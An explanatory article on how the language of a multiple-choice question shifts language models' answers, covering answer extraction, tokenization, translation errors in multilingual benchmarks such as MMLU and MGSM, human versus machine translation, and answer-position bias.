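# How the language of a multiple-choice question changes the answers of language models

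## What changes when a multiple-choice question is put in another language?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, usually with more English than any other language, and the finished model can often read and write dozens of languages. Researchers often use multiple-choice tests to find out what a model knows or which opinions it tends to express. When they give the same model the same question in English and then in German, they sometimes get two different answers. At least one of those answers is wrong if the question is factual. A question about values has no answer key, but the model appears to hold different opinions in the two languages.

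Evaluators like multiple choice because a program can mark thousands of answers almost at once, whereas somebody has to read and judge an essay. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) chose the format for that reason in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Their test, MMLU, has 15,908 questions, many from practice exams, in 57 subjects.

Most of this testing happens in English. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, point out that the major benchmarks are mostly English, and Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, say the same of studies of models' political leanings. The version of *MMLU* in Inspect Evals, a public collection on a UK government site, runs in English unless the user asks for one of 14 translations. One variant translates only the final question and keeps the worked examples in English. The evidence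 that a model is good at law, or leans left, is therefore usually its answers to English prompts, and the result may not hold when someone uses the model in German.

### From the model's output to a recorded answer

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by continuing the text it is given. It splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An evaluator therefore needs a prompt that the model is likely to continue with an answer, and a rule, called answer extraction, that turns the continuation into a chosen option.

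In the original MMLU set-up, the prompt opens with a line that announces multiple-choice questions on some subject. Up to five solved examples follow, then the question itself with options lettered A to D, and finally the word "Answer:". The evaluator looks at the probabilities of the four letter tokens in the next position and records the largest. Suppose the model gives A 0.05, B 0.60, C 0.03 and D 0.02. The recorded choice is B. The four numbers add up to only 0.70, because the model might also have begun with "The" or with the text of an option. An evaluator who wants a distribution over the options divides each number by 0.70, which lifts B to about 0.86. (A less common method, cloze prompting, drops the letters and compares the probabilities of the options' own words.)

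The division hides how much probability the letters had before it. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case. The prompt quoted a lettered question and then asked for a forecast, to be chosen from five numbers. The model, Qwen3-4B, gave the letter A a probability of nearly 1 as the next token, and the five numbers together about five trillionths. The scoring method would still have returned a plausible-looking distribution over the five numbers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes more ordinary failures, in which models open with a phrase like "I believe the answer is" or write "A" as a word in a sentence. The second mistake is easier to make in English than in German, because "A" is an English article but not a German one.

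The alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for a letter. This is often the only option, since many companies do not give outsiders the probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes one such search. The program takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid letter. Otherwise it searches the lines from last to first for a letter that stands alone, and if it finds none, it uses the first character, whatever it is. Parsing text suits models that reason in writing before they answer, because their first token is a poor guide to their final answer. But it can fail when a model doesn't answer in the expected format. In the results that Inspect Evals lists, GPT-5.1 scored 84% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. Gemini had started to talk through the problems instead of giving a letter, which the scorer marked as wrong, so the 0% does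 not mean that it knew none of the answers.

Written answers can also vary from run to run, because the model usually picks its tokens partly at random. An evaluator can ask the same question a hundred times, or with the options in different orders, and count how often the model picks each option to get the answer distribution.

### A question with a key and a question without one

A knowledge question has one correct option, so an evaluator can score the answer. A value question asks what is good, right or preferable, and has no correct option. Here is an invented example of each, in English and German.

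| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge question | Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? | Welches Gas macht den größten Teil der Erdatmosphäre aus? |
| Options | A. Oxygen; B. Nitrogen; C. Carbon dioxide; D. Argon | A. Sauerstoff; B. Stickstoff; C. Kohlendioxid; D. Argon |
| Value question | Grown-up children should live near their elderly parents. | Erwachsene Kinder sollten in der Nähe ihrer alten Eltern wohnen. |
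| Options | A. Agree strongly; B. Agree; C. Neither agree nor disagree; D. Disagree; E. Disagree strongly | A. Stimme voll und ganz zu; B. Stimme zu; C. Weder noch; D. Stimme nicht zu; E. Stimme überhaupt nicht zu |

The English and German versions of a question are called parallel items because they are meant to have the same meaning. It is hard to determine whether they do when the question is about values.

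The correct answer to the gas question is B, nitrogen, in both languages. If a model gives B a probability of 0.60 in English but only 0.40 in German, with oxygen at 0.25, it has become less sure, but it still chooses B and its score stays the same. It would lose the mark only if oxygen became more probable than nitrogen. These losses add up over a whole test. A model that gets 870 of 1,000 questions right in English and 840 right in German has a cross-lingual gap of three percentage points. Because the answer key defines which answers are correct, we can say that the model does worse in German, rather than just differently.

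Suppose an evaluator asks the question about parents 100 times in each language. In English the counts from A to E are 10, 30, 45, 12 and 3. In German they are 15, 50, 25, 8 and 2. The most frequent answer moves from "neither" to "agree", and the two kinds of agreement together rise from 40 to 65. Because the question has no answer key, neither set of answers is worse, and the evaluator can report only that the answer distribution shifted.

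### Five things that change at once

When an evaluator replaces an English prompt with a German one, intending to change only one thing, at least five things change: the wording, the tokens, the training text that the question resembles, the cultural cues, and how strongly safety training affects the answer.

The gas question is fairly safe to translate, since "Stickstoff" is the German word for nitrogen. The question about parents is harder. A translator can render "should" as "sollten", which sounds like advice, or as "sollen", which is closer to an obligation. "Stimme voll und ganz zu" means roughly "agree fully and completely", and people may be less willing to choose it than "agree strongly". Competent translators will disagree on such points. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official Spanish version of a 62-item political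 questionnaire with an independent machine translation, and the two differ in wording on 55 items. Languages also have different conventions for answering. Huang, Lu and Cai explain in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) that German has a word, "doch", for contradicting a negative question, while English speakers have only yes and no. A researcher who counts the opening words of answers can therefore mistake this grammatical difference for a disagreement in judgment.

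Translating a question also changes how it is split into tokens. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran the same texts through the tokenizers of six models and found an average of 1.23 tokens per word in English and 1.76 in German. Part of the difference comes from German spelling, which writes "Erdatmosphäre" as one word where English needs two, so the difference per sentence is smaller than the difference per word. These figures do not show that the splitting changes a model's answers, though a model that receives a word in fragments has more to piece together.

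A model's answer depends heavily on the training text that resembles the prompt, and there is far more such text for an English prompt than for a German one. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and German at 5.9%. Training data can be more lopsided than the web. Takase and Honda give a figure of about 40% English for Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and about 90% for the text used to train Meta's Llama 2. The imbalance probably makes no difference to the gas question, because any chemistry textbook in either language has the answer, but it could matter for an obscure fact that appears only on English pages. For the question about parents, the content may differ too, since people in different countries wrote the English and German texts about ageing and family. The two sets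 of text are not fully separate, however. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose training data included machine translations of English documents because there was too little good native German text. A German prompt to that model may resemble text that was first written in English.

The prompt language is also a hint about where the person asking lives. Sometimes the right answer depends on this. The number for the police, for example, is 110 in Germany and 999 in Britain. *Location Not Found* (2026) describes a collection of such questions. The effect extends to questions that mention no place. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models drew on different cultural contexts when asked for ordinary advice in different languages. Asked in German about grown-up children and their parents, a model may base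 its answer on German families. This is not obviously a fault, since a counsellor who took a client's country into account would not seem inconsistent.

The last difference is in safety training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to be careful with sensitive ones. This training rarely happens outside English, and where it does it covers a handful of languages with plenty of available text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. German may well be one of those languages, but Yoruba, a low-resource language with little text to train on, is less likely to be. Nitrogen is not a sensitive subject, so the gas question should be unaffected. But if developers have taught a model, mostly in English, to stay neutral on contested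 questions, it may do so less reliably in German.

That would explain why "neither" fell from 45 answers to 25 in the invented result above, but so would several other things. "Weder noch" is curter than "neither agree nor disagree", which may make the model less likely to choose it. The German training text may contain more praise for families who live close together. Or the model may have answered about Germany. The raw difference doesn't reveal which of these caused it. These effects can also cancel out, so two identical distributions do not prove that nothing changed. Some of the difference may not come from language. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports that rotating the options changed GPT-4.1 mini's answer to about a fifth of English MMLU questions.

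To find out why the answers change, an evaluator has to vary one thing and hold the rest as constant as possible, for example by using a second translation into the same language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with machine translations. The broad differences between languages largely remained, although results for individual models changed, so the particular official wording was probably not the main cause there. The experiment doesn't rule out the other possible causes, and it doesn't completely isolate the effect of wording, because new wording also changes the tokens.

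### One set of answers or one for each language

Labat and colleagues asked models questions from the European Values Study, a large opinion survey, in eight languages. They named two simple hypotheses about how a multilingual model might answer questions about values. The polyglot hypothesis is that the model gives the same answer in every language, like one person who speaks several languages. The multitude hypothesis is that the answer depends on the language of the question, as if the model contained many single-language models with different values.

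On the question about parents, the polyglot hypothesis predicts that the English and German answer distributions will match, apart from chance differences. The multitude hypothesis predicts that they will differ, and also requires answers to be fairly steady within each language. If a model answers "agree" and "disagree" about equally often in both English and German, its two distributions match, but it hardly has a settled opinion in either language. A model could also fit different hypotheses on different questions, giving the same answer in every language on one and answers that vary by language on another.

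Both hypotheses describe patterns of answers, and the same pattern can have more than one cause. A model with a single set of values would look like a multitude if it interpreted "sollten" and "should" differently. A model whose German training text was mostly translated from English might look like a polyglot because that text contained few opinions written by German speakers.

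## How far do scores fall outside English, and how much of the fall comes from the test?

Measuring the gap between languages requires the same questions in each one, and the cheapest way to get them is to translate an English test. A lower score in Swahili may then mean that the model is worse at answering in Swahili, or that the translation contains mistakes that would mislead anyone. The strongest models now score so close to the maximum in many languages that a few bad translations can account for most of the gap.

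### The tests

Most multilingual knowledge tests are based on MMLU, an English exam with 57 subjects. OpenAI's version, MMMLU, was translated by professionals into 14 languages, from German and Chinese to Swahili and Yoruba. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 languages, including English. Professionals translated or corrected the questions in 14 of them, and crowdsourced contributors worked on another 11. The remaining 16 have only machine translations. MMLU-ProX is a 29-language version of MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Guessing among ten options gives a score of about 10%, compared with 25% for MMLU's four, which leaves more room for real differences in scores.

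INCLUDE takes its questions from local exams in 44 languages, such as school and professional licensing tests, rather than translating them. The wording is therefore natural, and the content is what people in those countries study. But the questions differ between languages, so if a model scores 70% in Greek and 80% in Korean, the Greek exams may just have been harder. INCLUDE can measure how well a model does on Greek exams, but it can't measure the gap between languages, because that requires the same questions in each language.

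### The size of the gap

A few years ago, the gap between English and some other languages was large enough to see without a careful test. In OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On translated versions, it scored 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. These questions usually have four options, so the Yoruba score is about what guessing would give. The Amharic score is far below that, probably because the model often failed to produce an answer the scorer could read. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic.

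By 2026, some models averaged above 90% on multilingual tests. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 92.67% on MMMLU's 14 languages in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports averages over the 42 languages of Global MMLU of 94.0% for that model, 93.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 89.0% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%.

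An average over 42 languages says little about any one of them. A model that scored 95.5% in 35 languages and 86.5% in the other seven would also average 94.0%, and speakers of those seven languages would get three times as many wrong answers. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* reports scores by language on Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version of Global MMLU. The leading models are from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95 in English and 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 in English, 94 in Chinese and Spanish, 93 in French and 92 in Hindi. So the best models of that time scored one to three points lower in languages with plenty of training text than in English. At least some of them had a wider gap in other languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95 in English, 94 in Spanish and 93 in Chinese,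 but averaged only 91 over all the languages, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, so its scores in the other languages must average roughly 90.

The most detailed recent figures come from smaller, open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 "decision models" in November 2026. These are general language models trained further to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They suit jobs such as sorting customer requests or blocking harmful ones. The study matched 23,746 items in 13 languages with their English counterparts, in tasks ranging from exam questions to judging whether a text is toxic. In English, the models got between 87% and 91% right on the full set of tasks. The table gives the average change from English on the parallel items,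 in percentage points.

| Language | All parallel items | Human-translated items only |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| German | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| French | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Russian | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −3.2 |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −5.6 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −5.9 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −8.8 |
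| Tamil | −7.8 | −6.8 |

All 25 models did worse in each of the 13 languages than in English, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the task. On average, the models lost 13 points in Swahili and 20 in Tamil on knowledge questions, and 4 points in both languages on reasoning tasks. Scores for recognising a text's topic hardly fell, even though people had translated all of those items. A model can apparently get the gist of a Swahili text and still miss what it implies, or fail to find the fact needed to answer a question about it.

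The losses also depend on the model, especially in Tamil. Eight of the 25 models share a base, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil. The other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer's model built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points, while its model built on Google's Gemma 4 lost 3.0. In German, Spanish and Malay, no group of models lost more than 2.2 points.

Du and colleagues also recorded each model's confidence, the probability it gave to the option it chose. Averaged over all the languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points but confidence fell by only 1.8. This matters if, for example, a company accepts a model's answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, set so that 95% of accepted answers are right in English. With the same threshold in Tamil, only 90% of accepted answers were right, so the error rate among them doubled. The company wouldn't know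 this unless it tested the model on Tamil questions with known answers.

### Whose knowledge the questions ask for

MMLU would still be an American exam even if it were translated perfectly into Yoruba. To measure how American it is, Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and gave them to 200 annotators, some paid professionals and some community contributors. At least three annotators marked whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators gave it one of these labels.

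By that rule, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of the questions with a culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of those concerned the United States. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. About 68% of the questions in the humanities were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

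Each question in the exam's "Moral Scenarios" subject describes an action and has the model judge whether it is wrong. The instructions specify moral standards in the US, so a question about values becomes a question about American opinion, with an answer key. If the key says an action is wrong, a model that marks it as acceptable because people in Lagos would accept it loses the point in any language.

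It's less clear how much these questions contribute to the gap between English and other languages. The same question about American law appears in both the English and the Yoruba test, so its content alone doesn't favour either language. But a model has probably read about American law mostly in English, so it has to apply what it learned in English to a question in Yoruba. It might not have to do this for a topic that Yoruba texts discuss at length. A translated exam may therefore show a larger gap than a Yoruba speaker would find when asking about Nigerian law, and it doesn't test whether the model knows any Nigerian law.

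Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, on the culturally sensitive questions alone, and on the culturally neutral ones alone. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, there was an average of 5.7 rank changes per language on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. They conclude that developers should publish scores for the two sets of questions separately.

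That advice seems sound, but the figures overstate the role of culture. The neutral questions are 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. There are only about 800 sensitive questions, so chance affects their ranking more. The two sets also differ in subject. Science, technology and mathematics make up 45% of the neutral questions, while the humanities make up more than half of the sensitive ones. A model that is strong in physics and weak in history would change rank between the sets even if no question were culturally biased. A fairer comparison would match the two sets for size and subject.

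### Translation errors

Translators also make ordinary mistakes. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied EU20, a set of five English tests that its makers ran through the translation service DeepL into 20 European languages. Some of the faults they found change the question completely:

- In a French item from MMLU, the English option "Wrong" became "Faux". In English the word was a moral judgment. "Faux" means that a statement is untrue, so the French item asks about facts.
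- In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet and cubic feet became metres and cubic metres, which invalidates the calculation.
- In a Danish science question, "shorter distance" became "kortere tid", which means "shorter time". A question about how far something travels before it stops turned into one about how long it takes.

In each case the tested model answered the English version correctly and the translation incorrectly, which a scorer would have counted as a weakness in French, Slovenian or Danish.

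Some errors in translated questions come from the English original. One English science question has "terrestrial plants" where the writer plainly meant "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the error with "terrestrische Pflanzen". Thellmann and colleagues kept such cases separate from translation errors, because counting them together would overstate the damage that translation does.

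They then estimated how much the errors cost. Professional linguists had marked errors in 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages, but this was too few for the purpose, so four language models marked errors in a larger sample. The main analysis used 651 translated items and the answers of eight other models to them, nearly 5,000 answers in all. For each answer the researchers fitted this equation:

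Pr(correct) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, S is 1 if the English original does, and E is 1 if the model solved the question in English. Each is otherwise 0. C adjusts for differences in difficulty between languages and tests, and in ability between models. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and each β is a weight estimated from the data. The weight of interest is β_T, which measures how much worse models do on mistranslated items than on clean ones when the model, language, test and English result are the same.

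The chance of a correct answer was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower when an item had a marked error, depending on which of the four models did the marking. For questions the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. When GPT-5.2 did the marking, 63% of the answers were to items with at least one error, and the average drop was 6.8 points. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 4.3 points over the whole test. That is more than twice the gap that Du and colleagues found for German, French or Spanish, although the tests and models are different.

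The 4.3 figure is approximate. The markers were unreliable, and even the best of them, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with the professionals (0.55 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Most of the errors it marked were probably harmless slips, but a few reversed the meaning, and the average combines both kinds. The study is also correlational. Long technical questions are harder to translate and may also be harder to answer in a second language. Accounting for whether the model got the English version right only partly corrects for this, because the equation doesn't distinguish questions the model barely solved in English from those it solved easily. However, an earlier study of a single language also found that mistranslations lower scores. In Plaza and colleagues (2024), as Thellmann and colleagues recount, mistranslations in a Spanish version of MMLU lowered GPT-4's accuracy by between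 6% and 13%.

Thellmann and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been without translation errors, and found that the order of the models hardly changed. They suggest that errors lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, so a translated test can rank models correctly while giving all of them scores that are too low. This may well be true, but the calculation is weak evidence for it. The equation uses a single coefficient, β_T, for all eight models, which assumes that errors affect them about equally, so it could hardly have changed their order much. To test the idea properly, someone would have to correct the items and run the models again.

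### Correcting a maths test

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) did this with another test, MGSM, which consists of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages from English. The model has to produce a number instead of choosing an option, but a program still has to find that number in the model's text. Researchers have long used the test to compare languages. The team first ran 11 models in the usual way. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French, 17.6 points lower, although French is one of the best-resourced languages. The French result looked very odd because the model scored 95.2% in Swahili.

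Some of the errors came from the scoring program. It followed English conventions, deleting commas and treating a full stop as a decimal point. In French, these conventions can be reversed, so the program recorded "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and a price of "60,00" as 6000. In Bengali, some models answered in Bengali numerals, which the program failed to match with the answer key.

The rest came from mistranslated questions. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asked how many are. Another says that an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon, but the German version said "5 times less". In a third, a shopkeeper rounds prices to the nearest dollar, but the German version had the shopkeeper round up. A model that understood the German correctly would be marked wrong on all three. Professional human translators made these mistakes.

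Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and replaced the scoring program, and measured the effect of each change separately. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model and language | Original | New scoring only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
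| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

Correcting the scoring and the questions, without changing the models, reduced GPT-5's French gap from 17.6 points to 1.2 (three questions out of 250) and eliminated its German gap. The two corrections contributed about equally to the change in French, while the change in German came entirely from the questions. For Gemma 3 27B in Bengali, nearly all of the change came from the scoring. A researcher who looked only at the left-hand column would reasonably have concluded that GPT-5 had a serious problem with maths in French.

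The way the team found bad questions makes the result somewhat weaker than it looks. Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated question, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. If models still couldn't solve it, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original. A question that strong models failed because they were weak in Japanese would also have been revised into a form they could solve. So the method was bound to shrink the gap for strong models, whatever the cause of their failures. The German examples show that many of the errors were real, and the scoring fix doesn't have this problem, but some of the improvement may come from making questions easier.

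The method also misses errors that don't stop models from giving the expected answer. One German problem had Thursday where the English had Tuesday, which made it unsolvable as written. Most models answered correctly, as if it said Tuesday, and the team noticed the mistake only by reading the question.

After all the corrections, the weaker models still scored lower in Swahili than in English. GPT-OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected test, and Gemma 3 12B scored 12 points lower in Swahili. GPT-5 answered 98.4% of the same Swahili questions correctly, so the questions are solvable and the remaining gap must come from the weaker models. The strong models now get nearly everything right in every language, so school maths can no longer show whether they have a gap between languages. Peter and colleagues say that harder tests might still reveal one.

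### Human translations against machine translations

Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on the items they had translated themselves with a large language model (LLM), compared with 4.1 points on human translations and 5.3 on items that the makers of the original datasets had machine-translated. This is surprising if translation errors lower scores, because one would then expect careful human translations to give the highest scores.

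The three groups in that comparison contain different tasks and different languages, so the researchers ran a controlled version with two well-known tests that already had human translations. Belebele consists of multiple-choice questions about short passages. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. All 25 models answered the same items in English, in the human translation and in a new LLM translation.

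| Test | English | LLM translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

On Belebele, scores are 4.7 points below English when a person translated the test and 1.1 points below when an LLM did. On XNLI, the gap is 10.0 points with human translation and 4.1 with LLM translation. The choice of translator thus accounts for more than half of the measured gap in both tests. Scores were higher on the LLM translation in all 23 comparisons, one for each combination of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of them.

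One possible reason is that the human translators made more mistakes than the LLM. MGSM shows that professional translators do make mistakes, and the Vietnamese figures for XNLI look suspicious too. The models lost 14.4 points in Vietnamese on the human version of XNLI and 5.0 on the LLM version, but only 2.6 over all tasks together. It's hard to see why they would be so bad at this one task in Vietnamese unless the human translation was faulty. If translation mistakes are the main reason, scores on the LLM versions are more accurate, and the models are better in other languages than most published figures suggest.

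Du and colleagues prefer the explanation that LLM translations are easier for these models than text a person wrote or translated, because they stay close to the English source. Suppose an English passage and the question about it both say "doctor". A human translator into German might write "Arzt" in the passage and "Mediziner" in the question, because good German style avoids repetition. An LLM might write "Arzt" both times, and then a model can find the answer by matching words. This example is invented, but such differences are common in translation. Thellmann and colleagues cite Choenni and colleagues (2024), who found that machine-translated tests can overestimate what models can do, especially in low-resource languages. If this explanation is right, the small gap is misleading. People who write to a model in Tamil don't write translated English, so the harder human text is a better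 guide to the answers they will get.

The two explanations can both be true, and the scores alone can't separate them. Comparing models helps a little. If a translation is so wrong that the answer key no longer fits, every competent model should lose the point, whereas correct text that is less like English should mainly hurt models that are weak in the language. On the same Tamil items, models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points on average and those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Translation errors can't easily explain that 11-point difference, because both groups faced the same errors. So at least the Qwen3.8 models have a real and large gap in Tamil, which an evaluator who used only LLM translations might underestimate. The comparison doesn't help for German or French, where all the models lose about two points.

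Bilingual readers could check this directly by reading the items that models fail in the human version but pass in the LLM version, and sorting them into mistranslations and correct but harder translations. They would also need to read a sample of items that models got right, since the MGSM team found that models can answer a broken question correctly. They could then fix the mistranslations without making the rest of the text more like English.

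The two versions give a rough range. The true gap on Belebele is smaller than 4.7 points if the human translations contain errors, and larger than 1.1 if the LLM translations are too easy. By the same reasoning, the gap on XNLI is between 4 and 10 points. These are averages over languages, and for Tamil on Belebele the range is 6.2 to 15.3 points. Du and colleagues' headline figures use LLM translations for about a fifth of the items outside English, so they probably understate the gap a little if those translations are too easy. Global MMLU is harder to interpret because 16 of its 42 languages have machine translations that no person has corrected. Mistakes in those translations would lower the scores, and closeness to English would raise them. When a developer reports an average of 94.0% on it, nobody can tell which effect is stronger in those 16 languages without examining the items.

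## Does the multiple-choice format work the same way in every language?

Even when a multiple-choice question is translated perfectly, the order of the options, their labels, and the program that turns the model's output into a choice can each favour one option regardless of what it says. This effect may be stronger in one language than in another. It usually lowers scores on knowledge questions, while on value questions it looks like an opinion.

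### Favourite places and favourite letters

The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) got 84% of 50 multiple-choice questions right. It answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly across the four letters. The system may have favoured the letter D or the last option in the list, but we can't tell which from the counts because D always came last.

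Both habits are plausible. "A" may be a more common token than "D" in English text, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests, and the model has read the last option most recently. An evaluator can separate the two effects by labelling the list D, C, B, A or by leaving the letters out. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried both. Moving the letters changed little, but removing them cut the spread in accuracy between answer positions from 5.5 to 1.0 points for GPT-3.5, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for the small model Falcon-7B. So the letters seem to have caused most of the bias in GPT-3.5 and about half of it in Falcon-7B.

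Those models are old, and letters don't always strengthen a model's preference for a position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had newer models write multiple-choice questions. The models put the correct answer first even more often without letters than with them. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result suggests that models can prefer a position even without labels.

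### The size of the effect, and what rotation does

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. A model with no preference for any position would score the same each time. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

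Some newer models hardly react to the order of the options. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked three closed models the same MMLU questions with the options in different orders, and also asked them twice in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer to 1.6% of the questions when the order changed and to 1.7% when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed, at 21.0% against 16.8%. Most of these changes were therefore random, though without the repeated questions they would have seemed to come from the order.

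The usual remedy is to rotate the options. A question with four options needs four rotations, so that each option appears once in every position. A fixed bias toward one position then helps all the options equally. (All possible orders would take 24 runs, or 120 for five options.) Repeating a question a hundred times in one order doesn't remove the bias, but only measures it more precisely.

Ok and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the effect of answer position, using 41 open-weight models and 12 tests. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on the position of the correct answer. Estimating a model's preference for each letter and dividing it out of the model's probabilities reduced this variation to 9.6 points. Asking each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplying the two probabilities for each option, reduced it to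 8.2 points.

Only the second remedy made the answers much steadier, but the steadier answers were often wrong. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. On a five-point opinion scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the middle option is third in both directions, so reversal leaves a preference for the third place intact.

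### When the model is less sure in one language

In an example from Ok and colleagues, the small model Phi-3-mini chose A in all four rotations of the answer options when asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It was right when A was "heat" and wrong when A was "electrical", "solar" or "light". They call this a flip because the content of the chosen answer changes with the order of the options.

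Flips happen mostly when a model is unsure. Across models and tests, the flip rate was lower where accuracy was higher (rank correlation of −0.95). The two most probable options were also closer in probability on questions that flipped. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller probability gap about 85% of the time.

This matters for language because of a simple identity. Over a full set of rotations, a stable question puts its answers evenly on all the letters, so only flipping questions can make the totals uneven:

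unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness among flipping questions

Suppose 20% of questions flip in English, and 40% of the answers to those questions are A. If the remaining answers are spread evenly over the four options, the overall share of A is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% = 28%, three points more than an even split. If 40% of questions flip in Yoruba, the share of A rises to 31%. The excess doubles even though A still makes up 40% of the answers to questions that flip.

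A weaker grasp of the language should therefore give habits more influence. Li and colleagues provide some evidence from repeating their experiment on MMMLU in four other languages, where they asked the models to think step by step before answering. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst position, in points.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
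| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The gaps are mostly larger outside English, but weaker understanding of the other languages can't fully explain this, because it's hard to believe that GPT-5.2 understands Chinese much less well than Arabic. Some of the large gaps may come from answer extraction, since the program counted only exact matches with the option labels. The samples outside English were also small (1,425 questions per language), so differences of a point or two may be chance. None of these languages is low-resource, and nobody appears to have counted flips on parallel items in a low-resource language, where the effect should be largest.

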